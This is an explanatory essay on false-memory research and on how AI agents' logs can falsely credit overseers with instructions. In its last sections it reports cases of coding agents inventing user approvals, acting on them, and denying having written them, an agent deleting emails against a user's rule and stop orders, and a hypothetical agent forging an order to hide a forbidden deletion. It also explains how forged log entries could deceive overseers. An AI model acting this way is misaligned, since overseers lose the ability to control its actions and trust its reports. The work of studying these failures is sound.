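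The analysis covered 165 students who watched a slideshow about a wallet theft and answered ten questions on 15-point scales, such as how tall the thief was. Later they reviewed their answers, but the researchers had moved three of them by four points. Someone who had said the thief was 5 feet 10 inches tall might see 6 feet. The researchers told half of the students that the answers were their own and the other half that they came from another participant. Each answer came with a follow-up question, such as what brand the thief's jacket was, to make the students think about the answer.

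When the students answered the original questions again, their answers to the three altered items moved about one point towards the false version. Their answers to the other items didn't shift overall. When students changed their answer to an altered item, they moved towards the false version 81.5% of the time. A shift of one point out of four is modest, and the average doesn't show whether most people moved slightly or a few fully adopted the false answer.

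Students who thought the answers were their own were no more influenced than students who thought they were a stranger's. By one measure they were less influenced, possibly because some noticed the changes. Cochran couldn't determine how many did, because estimates ranged from 4% to 36% depending on how much suspicion counted as noticing.

*(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes the second experiment, which measured detection better. Participants watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of six photographs. Some later saw a different face presented as their choice, and over half of them didn't notice. When they viewed the lineup again, 54% of those who had missed the swap changed their choice, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it.

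People with a poor memory of the thief would be more likely both to miss the swap and to change their minds, so the gap between 54% and 13% doesn't by itself show that the false record changed anyone's memory. The faces people switched to are better evidence. Stille and colleagues report that 57% of the people who missed the swap and changed their choice switched to the substituted face. About 20% would have done so if they had picked at random from the other five photographs. Multiplying 54% by 57% suggests that about 31% of everyone who missed the swap ended up choosing the substituted face.

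Stille and colleagues found a larger effect with their kidnapping film. When participants had accepted an altered answer, 68% of their later answers moved towards it. For unaltered items, only 19% of answers changed at all. But the final questionnaire came immediately after the discussion, and people who had just defended an answer may have wanted to be consistent. The researchers tried to limit this by using a different answer format and explicitly asking participants what they remembered of the film.

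Not every experiment has found a lasting effect. Stille and colleagues describe lineup research in which only two of 37 people changed their choice a day after a swap, and neither chose the substituted face, but hardly anyone had been fooled by the swap. In their work on typed statements, Sagana and colleagues cite evidence that people can often recall their original choice fairly accurately after a swap. They therefore suspect that many people who accept a false record still remember the true one but don't rely on that memory.

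The effect can last longer than a laboratory session. Cochran and colleagues describe a study in which people rated their own psychological symptoms and researchers then raised some of the ratings. More than 60% of participants didn't notice. A week later, the participants who hadn't noticed rated the symptoms with raised ratings higher than the other symptoms.

Cochran and colleagues also discuss the conviction of Samuel Lawson for a 2003 shooting at a campsite. Police asked a survivor leading questions in hospital, while she was medicated and unable to speak, until her answers identified Lawson. She later had no memory of the interview, but after reviewing her answers, she came to believe, and then to remember, that he was the gunman. At trial she said she "always knew it was him". Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014, more than eight years after the conviction.

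The record in that case accurately reported her answers, but those answers reflected what the police had suggested rather than what she remembered. Her injuries and the repeated interviews make it impossible to isolate the effect of reading the record. Still, an overseer could be in a similar position if an agent's suggestions led them to give an instruction and the agent showed it to them weeks later.

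A person may also come to believe a claim about their past without remembering anything. In another murder investigation that Cochran and colleagues describe, an investigator persuaded a suspect's ex-wife to tell the suspect, falsely, that he had confessed to her years before. He denied it at first, but months later, with no document to look at and only the word of someone he trusted, he said that he had confessed. He said so again in court, but added that he had no memory of it.

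### Diaries and older memories

Diary studies test people on records of their own lives after months or years. In *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories* (Conway, Collins and colleagues, 1996), two diarists recorded true and false events and thoughts for five months. Seven months later, they tried to tell the true entries from the false ones. They recognized a high proportion of the true entries and wrongly accepted false thoughts more often than false events.

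The diarists usually remembered true events in some detail, while true thoughts only felt familiar. The false entries they accepted felt familiar or came with no feeling of memory. If this applies to instructions, an overseer who remembers the moment of sending an order to clear out the backups has better evidence that the order is genuine than one who only remembers wanting to clear them out. Only two people took part, and they had written the false entries themselves. They could sometimes have spotted a false entry because they remembered inventing it, which would not help someone detect a change another person had made.

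Participants did less well in a diary study by Merckelbach, Wessel and Horselenberg (1997), cited by Sagana and colleagues. They tended to accept altered fragments of their diaries as genuine. Sagana and colleagues suggest that people may need little evidence to accept a record of an everyday activity. The same may be true of a routine instruction, which an overseer has few reasons to question.

*Recognition accuracy for original and altered verbal memory reports in older adults* (2009) tested whether 33 people could tell their own descriptions of events in their lives from altered versions a year later. They judged the reports accurately when the events were recent or emotionally intense, and when the changes were to central details. They made more mistakes about events from long ago and about changes that were plausible and peripheral.

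### Why detection ranges from 9% to 89%

Part of this range comes from how researchers count. Wu's 9% includes only objections made at the time, while the 89% for recently typed statements also includes changes people reported afterwards. If only immediate objections count, the rates are 9% for Wu's swapped answers and 75% for the typed statements.

Much of the remaining difference seems to depend on how well people know what they originally wrote or chose. People remember text better when they composed it, as in the chatbot experiment, while someone choosing between two similar answers may hardly remember either. But choosing doesn't always lead to poor detection. In Sagana and colleagues' 2014 lineup experiments, participants immediately noticed 65% to 68% of swapped faces. The participants had watched the people in films, and the lineup question had a right answer.

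An overseer may find it harder to notice a changed approval than a changed message, because clicking "approve" on one of two suggested plans is more like Wu's task, while typing an order is more like writing a witness statement. Nobody has compared the two directly.

People get worse at detecting changes over time, but how quickly depends on the material. Within 48 hours, the share of swapped lineup choices that people missed rose from about a third to 68%, while detection of changes to typed statements hardly fell. In an experiment described by Cochran and colleagues, researchers altered people's answers about their own misconduct, for example from "never" to "sometimes" for shoplifting. People missed about 15% of these changes when they saw them soon afterwards and 36% after a week.

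The misconduct experiment also suggests that people notice more when a change matters to them, since accepting the false answer meant admitting to something like theft. In other research that Grassi and colleagues review, children detected about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. But when Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance of winning a voucher, those participants didn't report more swaps. The reward didn't make the choice between two photographs more meaningful to them, and they were already highly motivated.

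Plausible changes are easier to miss, as with the bystanders who walked their bicycles away, and so are smaller ones. In Stille and colleagues' experiment, the answers that people corrected had moved by 60 millimetres on average, and those they accepted by 49. A log that recorded "sell the company" would probably surprise any overseer. But "delete the old backups" looks like ordinary maintenance, even though changing "archive" to "delete" reverses the purpose of the order.

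Whether people read or listen affects detection more than almost any other factor. In the experiment by Christianson and colleagues, the detection rate was 71.6% for reading and 15% for listening. Readers can slow down or go back, while listeners have to keep up with the speaker. Those who read aloud also had to attend to every word, which someone skimming a log does not, and the listeners had to interrupt the experimenter to object. An agent that reads old instructions aloud over a phone could make errors much harder to catch than one that displays them.

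Telling people to look for errors probably helps, as Johansson and colleagues expected, but people still miss many of them. Christianson and colleagues told their participants to search for mistakes, and the participants missed more than a quarter when reading and most when listening.

The typed statements are the best available comparison for the overseer who typed "archive" three weeks ago. The overseer's text is much shorter, which should make it easier to remember, and losing the backups could matter a great deal to them. But each witness in these experiments wrote only one statement about one film, while an overseer may send dozens of similar instructions a week. The overseer may clearly remember dealing with the backups but not which verb they used.

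## Fabricated pictures, videos and stories about your past

An overseer who typed "archive" in an instruction and later reads "delete" may remember the original word. If someone invented the whole instruction, the overseer can only notice that they don't remember writing it, which may not seem odd because people forget many routine messages.

For thirty years, psychologists have presented people with invented events from their own pasts, from balloon rides to thefts, and counted how many come to accept them. This acceptance can take different forms. Suppose an agent shows the overseer a forged order to delete the old backups. The overseer may simply accept it and say, "if it's in the log, I suppose I did." They may be convinced that they gave the order but remember nothing about it, just as people believe they had vaccinations as babies. Or they may seem to remember giving it, perhaps with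 details like the disk-space warning that prompted it. Researchers call a conviction without a memory a false belief, and most of them reserve "false memory" for cases in which the person seems to remember the event, though headlines tend to use the term for all of these cases.

People use the word "remember" loosely, so it is easy to mistake a belief that something happened for a memory of it. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) describes a study in which two-thirds of participants seemed to say they remembered nonexistent footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. When the researchers asked more detailed questions, they found that 80% of these answers expressed a belief rather than a memory.

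People can also remember something they no longer believe. The psychologist Jean Piaget vividly recalled a man trying to kidnap him when he was an infant. Years later he learned that his nanny had made the story up, but he could still "remember" it.

### A doctored video, step by step

*Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) measured belief and memory separately, using a method that Nash, Wade and others had developed. Each of the 20 participants sat facing a researcher while a camera filmed them both. The researcher performed 26 simple actions, such as saluting or rubbing the table, for 12 seconds each. After each action, the participant copied it.

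After the participant left, the researcher filmed himself performing two more actions. The team combined this footage with a shot of the participant watching something else. The fake clips appeared to show the participant watching the extra actions, but not performing them. Since participants had copied every action they watched, the clips implied that they had copied these too.

Two days later, participants watched a three-minute video twice. It contained ten real clips and the two fakes. After solving anagrams for a few minutes, they used scales from 1 to 8 to rate how strongly they remembered performing various actions, and then how strongly they believed they had performed them. The list included actions they had neither performed nor seen in the video. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake and asked for new ratings.

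| Action | Belief, before the truth | Belief, after | Memory, before the truth | Memory, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Suggested by a fake clip | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| New | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

Before learning the truth, participants gave 58% of the fake actions a memory rating of 7 or 8. This is a very strong effect, but the actions were trivial, participants had performed 26 others like them, and they had good reason to believe the video. Some of the high ratings may also have expressed belief rather than memory, since a number on a scale doesn't show what someone remembers.

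Once participants knew about the fakes, their belief that they had performed the fake actions fell to the same level as for new actions. Their memory ratings fell less and stayed above those for new actions. For a quarter of the fake actions, the memory rating was at least three points higher than the belief rating. Clark and colleagues think participants still had mental images that felt like memories. Some of these images may have come from the video, which had shown the researcher performing the actions only hours before.

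Ratings for the real actions fell too. The researchers suggest that memory and confidence weakened over time, but four hours is a short interval. Learning that some clips were fake may also have made participants doubt the genuine ones, as seems to happen when people listen for voice clones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In an earlier experiment by Nash and Wade, a doctored video did show participants doing something wrong. *Time to rewrite your autobiography?* (Wade and Laney, 2008) describes how the researchers filmed people playing a computer gambling game. Players took money from a "bank" when a green tick appeared on the screen and returned money when a red cross appeared. Two hours later, the experimenter accused them of taking money they should have returned. Half of them watched the doctored video, in which a red cross had replaced a green tick.

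Almost everyone who watched the video confessed. More than 70% also told someone secretly working with the researchers that they had made the mistake, which suggests that they believed they had. Neither measure shows that they remembered making it.

The participants in that video really had taken the money, and only the symbol on the screen was false. An intruder could alter an agent's log in the same way, by keeping the overseer's genuine "yes", which the overseer might well remember giving, and changing the question above it.

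### Photographs of a balloon ride

People have less to check a fake against when it shows a childhood event than when it shows something they did two days ago. In 2002, Wade and others showed 20 students three real photographs from their childhood and one fake. The researchers had made the fake by pasting a real childhood picture of each student into a photograph of a hot-air balloon ride, and family members had confirmed that the student never took such a ride. The students tried to remember all four events in three interviews over about two weeks.

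*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), a review written for expert witnesses, reports that after the first interview the researchers classified seven of the 20 participants (35%) as having some memory of the ride, but only one memory was full. After the third interview, the total was ten (50%), with four clear memories. One participant recalled that the ride cost "$10 or something" and was "pretty certain" that their mother had taken the photograph from the ground.

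Even participants with clear memories had doubts, rating the chance that the balloon ride had happened at 67% on average, according to Brewin and Andrews. Those with partial memories put it at 25%. In a recent Norwegian replication that used a Viking ship instead of a balloon, eight of 20 students developed a memory, and six of these memories were clear.

A written story may be more effective than a doctored picture at making people remember something that never happened. Garry and Wade compared a doctored photograph of a balloon ride with a written story about the ride. Of those who read the story, 82% reported at least some image or memory of the ride, compared with 50% of those who saw the photograph. By a stricter standard, the figures were 41% and 29%. People who read a story have to imagine the scene themselves, and what they imagine may feel more like their own memory than a picture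 made by someone else.

Real photographs can also help people form false memories. Lindsay and others falsely told students that they had once got into trouble for putting Slime, a toy, in their teacher's desk. Of those who only heard the story, 23% formed a false memory, compared with 65% of those who also received their real class photograph from that year. Although the photograph was not evidence of the prank, it probably helped them picture the classroom and the people in it. A forged order in a log would likewise appear among real messages about real projects, which might help an overseer imagine having written it.

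### Lost in the mall

The best-known experiment of this kind used only a story. In 1995, Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people short descriptions of four events from their early childhood. Relatives had supplied three, and the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five, cried, and got back to the family with an elderly woman's help. Participants wrote down what they remembered and then discussed the events in two interviews. Six participants (25%) reported a full or partial memory of getting lost.

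The study became famous in court cases about recovered memories of abuse. Critics objected that it was small and that it never defined a "full" or "partial" memory. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated it in Ireland with 123 participants, after publishing their plans and scoring rules.

Under their rules, each account was a full memory, a partial memory or no memory. In a full memory, the person clearly remembered the event apart from some minor details. In a partial memory, the person remembered some element of it, however small. Speculation didn't count, so someone who said "I suppose my mam would have been upset" counted as having no memory. Two people scored each account independently and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

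The share of participants with a false memory rose from 15% in the written stage to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. At the end, the researchers also asked participants directly whether they remembered the event and, if not, whether they believed it had happened.

| Response to the invented event | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Scored as a full memory | 8% |
| Scored as a partial memory | 27% |
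| Said they remembered it | 14% |
| Said they believed it but didn't remember it | 52% |

The scorers therefore found more than twice as many memories as the participants reported. But two-thirds of participants either remembered an event that their families said had never happened or believed that it had happened.

Participants could still tell true events from the false one to some extent. They said they remembered 75% of the true events, compared with 14% for the false one, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 if the averages are treated as one person's scores. The scorers' figures of 87% and 35% give a d′ of about 1.5. Participants also rated the false memories as less clear than the true ones (3.2 versus 6.1 out of 10) and were less willing to testify to them in court.

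When the researchers revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85% of participants correctly identified it. Many of them had apparently noticed that this story felt different but hadn't treated the difference as a reason to reject it. An overseer might therefore be better at spotting a forged order when asked "one of these orders may be forged; which is it?" than when asked "did you send this?" However, these participants knew that exactly one story was false, and they had spent weeks thinking about all four.

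Other people didn't reliably catch the participants' mistakes. Murphy and colleagues showed extracts from the interviews to 1,006 mock jurors without warning them that some memories might be false. According to Drouin and colleagues, the jurors judged 39% of the accounts of getting lost to be real memories. An auditor who reads an overseer's explanation of a forged order could be convinced just as easily.

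### How the memories form

Drouin and colleagues summarize an influential account of how false memories form. A person must find the event plausible, construct an image or story of it, and then mistake this construction for a memory. The last step is an error of source memory, much like forgetting that an idea came from a chatbot. In later versions, people usually come to believe the event happened before they seem to remember it.

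This would explain why false memories become more common over several interviews. Brewin and Andrews found that an average of 46% of participants reported some image or memory of the event in studies that told them to imagine it, compared with 27% in other studies. But imagining something gives people a reason to discount the image later, and participants in both groups of studies gave similarly low ratings of how much they believed the event had happened or remembered it. Some of the extra "memories" may have been descriptions of what the researchers had asked people to imagine.

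An agent could unintentionally encourage an overseer to imagine an event. If it asks "do you remember what made you decide to delete them?", then to answer, the overseer has to picture making that decision.

### The dispute over the numbers

Brewin and Andrews are the most persistent critics of claims that false memories are easy to create. They think a full memory requires both an experience of remembering, usually with images, and confidence that the experience is accurate. They reviewed 22 datasets from studies that tried to implant memories of childhood events. On average, 47% of participants reported some experience of remembering, however vague or speculative. The average was 25% when studies excluded images that participants didn't regard as memories, and only 15% had what looked like full memories. These averages come from partly different studies, so they don't show how the same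 people's reports would be classified under stricter criteria. Brewin and Andrews think even 15% may be too high, because participants often doubted memories that the researchers had classified as clear.

The scoring rules matter most for the highest reported rate of false memories. Shaw and Porter (2015) told 30 students that they had committed a theft or an assault between the ages of 11 and 14 and had come into contact with the police. Over three interviews, the researchers used social pressure, claims of strong evidence and guided imagery. They reported that 70% of the students developed rich false memories of the crime. To be counted, a student had to give at least ten details beyond those supplied and later say that they had believed the event happened. But a student could meet both conditions by believing the event happened and speculating about it at length, without remembering it.

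In 2018, other memory researchers rescored the same transcripts using two established sets of rules for separating memories from beliefs. Only 30% of the students had false memories under one set and 26% under the other. Under each, another 43% accepted or imagined the crime without seeming to remember it. Adding the two groups brings the total back to about 70%, so the lower figures come from a different definition of false memory.

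Another problem with the crime study, according to Brewin and Andrews, is that some students may have been remembering real events that their parents never knew about. The study's published examples include minor fights, and in a large British survey almost half of young people aged 11 to 17 said they had committed at least one crime.

In 2024, Andrews and Brewin made a similar argument about the Irish replication. They counted how many of six core details of the invented story, such as crying and the elderly woman, each false memory contained. The 43 people with false memories averaged only about 1.5. A fifth of those with supposedly full memories didn't explicitly recall being lost, and in about half of all the false memories, people also described similar events that may really have happened. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate could be as low as 4%, or about five people.

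The objection about real events has some merit. Murphy and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a third of everyone who started, because their relatives thought they might once have got lost in a shopping centre. Getting lost is therefore common, and some of the remaining relatives had probably forgotten a real incident. However, only three participants said they remembered the event at the start, at the end and after learning that it was invented. Leaving them out lowers the rate only from 35% to 33%.

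Supporters of the original work replied that false memories often borrow material from real ones, so a real element doesn't make the whole memory true. Accurate memories also leave out details and contain errors. Murphy and Greene added that some of the six core details were badly chosen, such as the child's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned. Counting details also gives the name of the mall as much weight as the fact of being lost, and it ignores whether people thought they remembered the event.

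Drouin and colleagues describe both the 70% and the 4% as outliers. They conclude that researchers disagree about how often false memories occur, but that experiments have clearly shown they can. This is a fair summary, though a modest conclusion after thirty years. The most useful figure may be the 14% of participants who said they remembered getting lost, since it doesn't depend on scoring rules. A joint analysis of eight earlier studies found a 22% rate of full or stronger false memories.

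The dispute matters less for an overseer than it does in court, because someone who only believes they gave an order will still say "yes" when an agent asks "did you order this?" Beliefs are also much easier to create than memories. An overseer might also remember a real order to clear out other files and mistake it for the forged order about the backups. Andrews and Brewin might not count this as a false memory, but the backups would still be lost.

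These rates don't carry over directly to instructions. People don't expect to remember much from the age of five, so a missing memory is no reason to doubt a parent's story. An overseer who doesn't remember an order they supposedly gave three weeks ago has more reason to doubt it, particularly if the order was unusual.

### What remains after the truth comes out

Murphy and Greene's team also tested whether the false memories went away in *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024). The interviewers told participants that the story was invented, then asked them about it again. Before the explanation, 52% believed in the event without remembering it. Immediately afterwards, only 7% believed in it at all. Memories faded more slowly. The share of people who said they remembered getting lost fell from 14% to 11%, and then to 6% three days later. Most of those who still remembered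 it no longer believed it had happened, as in the experiment with the doctored video.

One participant who still believed in the event explained that "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". More forceful methods have more lasting effects. Greene and colleagues describe a study in which 56% of participants had false memories after three highly suggestive interviews. Researchers then reminded them that memories can come from photographs or family stories, and explained how false memories arise. This reduced the figure to 23%. A year later, after a full explanation, about a quarter still accepted or remembered the event.

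An overseer who learns that an order was forged should therefore quickly stop believing they wrote it, but may still be able to picture typing it. That mental image could confuse them if the order comes up again months later, after they have forgotten the forgery.

### AI-edited images, deepfakes and chatbots

In the older experiments, researchers made the fakes by hand, one participant at a time. AI makes this much easier, but the AI-made material tested in experiments mostly shows people other than the participants.

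In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 photographs of scenes unrelated to their own lives, such as a wedding and a meeting of politicians. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, the participants saw a second set of images, labelled as enhanced by AI. One group saw the original photographs again. Another saw versions in which AI had changed 12 of them, for example by adding a military vehicle. Two more groups saw five-second AI videos, made either from the originals or from the edited photographs. Everyone then answered one question about each of the 24 original photographs. The main results cover the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

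People who saw the unedited photographs twice gave wrong answers 19% of the time. The rate was 24% for videos of the unedited photographs, 31% for edited photographs and 39% for videos of edited photographs. The study calls every wrong answer a false memory, but people gave many wrong answers even without seeing any false information. Editing the photographs added about 12 percentage points. Turning the edited photographs into videos added another seven, but the paper doesn't list that difference as significant.

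These participants misremembered details of a picture, so the experiment is more like altered witness statements than an invented childhood event. The label doesn't seem to have prevented the errors, but every group saw it, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Deepfakes, AI-made videos that show people doing or saying things they never did, haven't proved especially powerful at creating false memories. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*, showed 436 people clips from film remakes that don't exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. On average, 49% falsely remembered the remakes, but a written description worked just as well. In *Deepfake false memories*, 682 people saw fake news stories as plain text, with a photograph or with a deepfake video, and some of those who watched the deepfakes reported remembering the invented events. *The continued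 influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* is about a different effect, on whether viewers think a person in a video is guilty of a crime.

Chatbots can also introduce false details in conversation. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested a chatbot that interviewed people about a robbery, confirmed a false detail and elaborated on it. The detail was about the robbery, not about anything the participants had done. Pataranutaporn and colleagues review an experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test and misled them about as much as a human did.

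None of these AI experiments showed participants a fake of themselves, so the closest evidence comes from the hand-made balloon photographs and doctored videos. A test with personal deepfakes could well produce stronger effects, because personal details make false stories more convincing. When Desjardins and Scoboria included details from participants' own lives in the Slime story, such as their teacher's name, 68% reported some image or memory of the prank, compared with 36% without such details. Researchers had to get these details from parents, but an AI agent with access to someone's email already has plenty of similar information.

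But a forger may not need a deepfake. Written stories worked at least as well as pictures in the balloon experiment and as well as videos in the film experiment. A plausible line of text in a log takes almost no effort to produce, and it has no flickering face or odd voice to make an overseer suspicious.

### Memory distrust

Whether people accept a false record also depends on how much they trust their own memory. Gudjonsson and MacKeith introduced the term "memory distrust" for the profound doubt that some suspects developed about their memories under improper police questioning. Researchers now use it more broadly for any sceptical view of one's own memory, which may include worrying about forgetting real events or remembering events that never happened.

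People who distrust their memory seem to rely more on outside records, but most of the evidence for this is correlational. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which such people gave less weight to their own recollections. When they had reason to doubt a memory, they were also more likely to check it in easy but unreliable ways, such as asking someone else. This is consistent with the finding that people who distrusted their memory accepted more alterations to their own statements. However, people who strongly distrust their memory may also have worse memories, in which case relying on other sources could be sensible.

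Zhang and colleagues tried to make people distrust their memory. They showed 622 people 40 pictures and tested their memory of them the next day. During the test, they told some participants that some of their correct answers were wrong. One group heard that they often "recognized" pictures they had never seen, and another heard that they often failed to recognize pictures they had seen. A control group received no feedback. All three groups then took a second test, with a bonus for the highest scores.

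People who thought they had falsely recognized pictures became more reluctant to say that they had seen a picture before, while those who thought they were forgetful became more willing to say so. In signal detection terms, the feedback moved their threshold for saying yes. But it hardly changed how much they said they distrusted their memory. On a ten-point scale, the average worry about forgetting was 5.07 among those told they were forgetful and 4.52 in the control group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that distrust caused the shift. It also doesn't show that feedback makes people rely on records, because participants had none to consult.

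The shift itself still matters for overseers. If an agent keeps reminding its overseer of orders they have forgotten, the overseer gets much the same feedback as the group who were told they were forgetful, even if the agent is right every time. The overseer may then be more willing to agree that they gave the next order they don't remember, even if they never gave it.

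## When an agent credits its user with instructions they never gave

In the experiments on altered and invented records, researchers made the false material on purpose. An AI agent can also produce a false record of its user's instructions without anyone intending to deceive. In 2026, several users of AI coding agents found that their conversations contained instructions they hadn't given, and some of the agents had already acted on them.

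### How software stores a conversation

A language model receives a conversation as a single stream of text. Software inserts short codes, called role markers, to show whether each part came from the user, the model or a tool, such as a program that checks disk space. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the markers also show how much authority each part has. The model should carry out the user's requests but treat a tool's output only as information.

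The model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can predict a user's words as well as its own. It normally ends a reply with a marker, and the software then waits for the user. If the model leaves out the marker, it may go on to write the user's side of the conversation. An agent that has just asked "shall I delete the old backups?" might add "Human: yes, go ahead", because people often answer such questions that way. After that answer, the most likely next step is to delete the backups. Agents may be more prone to this than chatbots because their software often restarts the model when a tool finishes, without waiting for a person to type anything.

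For the agent to obey such a message, it also has to treat its own text as the user's. Ye and colleagues found that the role a model assigns to a text depends more on how the text sounds than on its marker. They trained simple classifiers to detect this role from the model's internal activity. The training data was the same web text inside different markers, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers.

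The researchers then tested a conversation about gardening on a small open model from OpenAI. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when they had the correct markers, 83% when they had none, and 85% when the markers labelled everything as the user's words. In other models, text that sounded like a user mostly registered as the user's even when its marker labelled it as coming from a tool.

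People also judge sources by such features, but the model gives little weight to a label that human memories don't have. The experiment used text that outsiders might insert into a conversation, so it is only indirect evidence about messages a model writes to itself.

### Reports from 2026

The software developer Gareth Dwyer described two cases from late January in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026). He had been running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without permission prompts. In one case, he asked it to preview a draft article and list the five worst errors. The agent listed five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors still in it.

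Dwyer noticed and asked the agent whether it had really just done that. It replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and republished the article, so the harm was small, but it didn't admit that it had written the order.

In the other case, the agent was looking for cheap flights and asked whether to search again for some missing routes. It then answered as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that Dwyer would check those routes by hand. This invented message stopped the work instead of authorizing more of it.

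Edward James Young's *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (2026) describes an agent that was monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. Between checks, the agent wrote messages to itself that began with "Human:" and then obeyed them, including some that told it to change how it monitored the runs. Over a couple of days, Young and a colleague saw this with two versions of the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Young doesn't say how long each message went unnoticed or whether the agent admitted writing it.

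A commenter on Young's post described a case from the end of March in more detail. The agent had asked whether to commit some changes (save them to the project's history). After a notice that a background task had finished, the agent itself wrote, "Yes, please commit." It had read one file when the user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that. The agent immediately agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it had changed nothing.

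In April, Dwyer collected further examples in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). One agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and insisted the user gave the order. Another asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval.

Other companies' products have the problem too. In May, a user of the code editor Cursor reported a case in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. The agent, running on Opus 4.7, had offered options A, B and C. A message in Chinese meaning "I choose B" then appeared, and the agent acted as if the user had sent it. The message carried the user's role marker and the timestamp "Wednesday, May 27, 2026, 9:25 AM". Someone reading that log weeks later would probably take the timestamp as a sign that the message was genuine.

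### A fault in the software or in the model?

Dwyer first blamed the software around the model. If that software had labelled some of the model's internal messages as the user's, the agent would have had good reason to insist that Dwyer had sent them.

Anthropic's release notes show that its software sometimes treated automatic messages as human ones. Before a fix that the news site Matins (2026) covered on 19 June, scheduled tasks and messages from other programs counted as keyboard input, so they could approve an action that was waiting for the user's permission.

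On 9 July, Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (2026) covered another release, which changed the notices an agent receives when a background task finishes. They now state that no human input has occurred. Anthropic says the purpose is "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". This is the closest a developer has come to acknowledging that Claude Code had acted on invented approvals, and it fits the March case, in which the false "yes" came straight after such a notice. Anthropic's explanation doesn't include how often this happened, and no developer seems to have published a measured frequency.

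Software can also record consent that a user never meant to give. In July, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it went ahead if a user didn't answer its question within a minute. Thariq, a developer, apologized and said the change should have been optional and announced. Thariq hadn't designed the question tool as a safety check, but had realized that some people used it as one. In the same discussion, users complained that a click to bring the window to the front could select an answer. A log of that click would be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that the user had agreed to anything.

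Add-ons can also make it unclear who wrote the text in a user's turn. Anthropic (2026) announced on 4 November that text an add-on attaches to a user's message would stay in the user's turn. Five days later, it stopped add-ons in one of its cloud products from replacing the user's answer to a question before the model read it. Neither note describes any resulting harm, but both show that text marked as the user's may not be what the user typed.

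Other evidence suggests that the mistakes come from the model. The word "Human:" in Young's cases looks like a role marker that the model wrote itself. Dwyer later doubted the software explanation because people had reported similar mistakes with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Many of the mistakes seemed to happen when a conversation neared the maximum length the model could handle. An independent tracker of Claude Code faults, yurukusa (2026), lists a report in which Opus 4.8 invented both a tool's output and a user's instruction. The tracker suggests that when the software cancels a tool's work and returns nothing, the model sometimes fills the gap with likely text.

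The Cursor case is the only one in which a developer publicly confirmed the causes. Staff blamed both the software and the model. The software had been adding "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off" even after complete replies, and the model had been copying role markers into its output, where they could look like messages from the user. Staff later said the unwanted "continue" messages had become much less common, but they were still working on the copied markers.

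Dwyer's case remains unexplained. The screen correctly showed the order as the agent's own message, but the agent attributed it to the user. Either the software had sent the model a different label from the one on the screen, or the model had misread a correct label. Only the exact text the model received could show which happened. Better labelling would fix the first fault, but might do little if the model judges who wrote a message by its style.

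### Four routes to a false record

An agent inventing a message is only one way a user can be credited with the wrong instruction in a log. The table shows how each way might affect the overseer's backups.

| Route | What really happened | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented message | The agent asked whether to delete the old backups, and the overseer didn't answer | "Yes, delete the old backups" |
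| Drifting summary | The overseer wrote "list the old backups, but don't delete any until I've checked" | "User wants the old backups deleted" |
| Over-reading | The overseer wrote "free up some disk space" | "Deleted the old backups as the user asked" |
| Deliberate fabrication | The overseer refused permission, and the agent deleted the backups anyway | A false order, which the agent inserted to cover this up |

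User reports, including the one Cursor's staff confirmed, are enough to show that invented messages occur. The evidence for the other three routes varies.

When a conversation gets too long, an agent's software usually has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. The summary can easily omit a condition such as "but don't delete any until I've checked". This seems to have happened in February to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same process had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting emails and kept going after she sent orders to stop from her phone, so she had to run to her computer to stop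 it.

Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, and it said, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". If the rule really had dropped out of the summary, the agent may only have been agreeing with her question. An agent's confession is therefore no better evidence of what happened than the denial Dwyer got.

In response to this risk, Anthropic changed Claude Code's request for a summary, which since 11 May has asked the model to preserve sensitive user instructions. But summaries have also become more common. On 30 October, Anthropic added a feature to some versions of Claude Code that summarizes a very long conversation when the user leaves it idle. The agent may then work from the summary, so a returning user could be discussing their instructions with an agent that has only a paraphrase of them.

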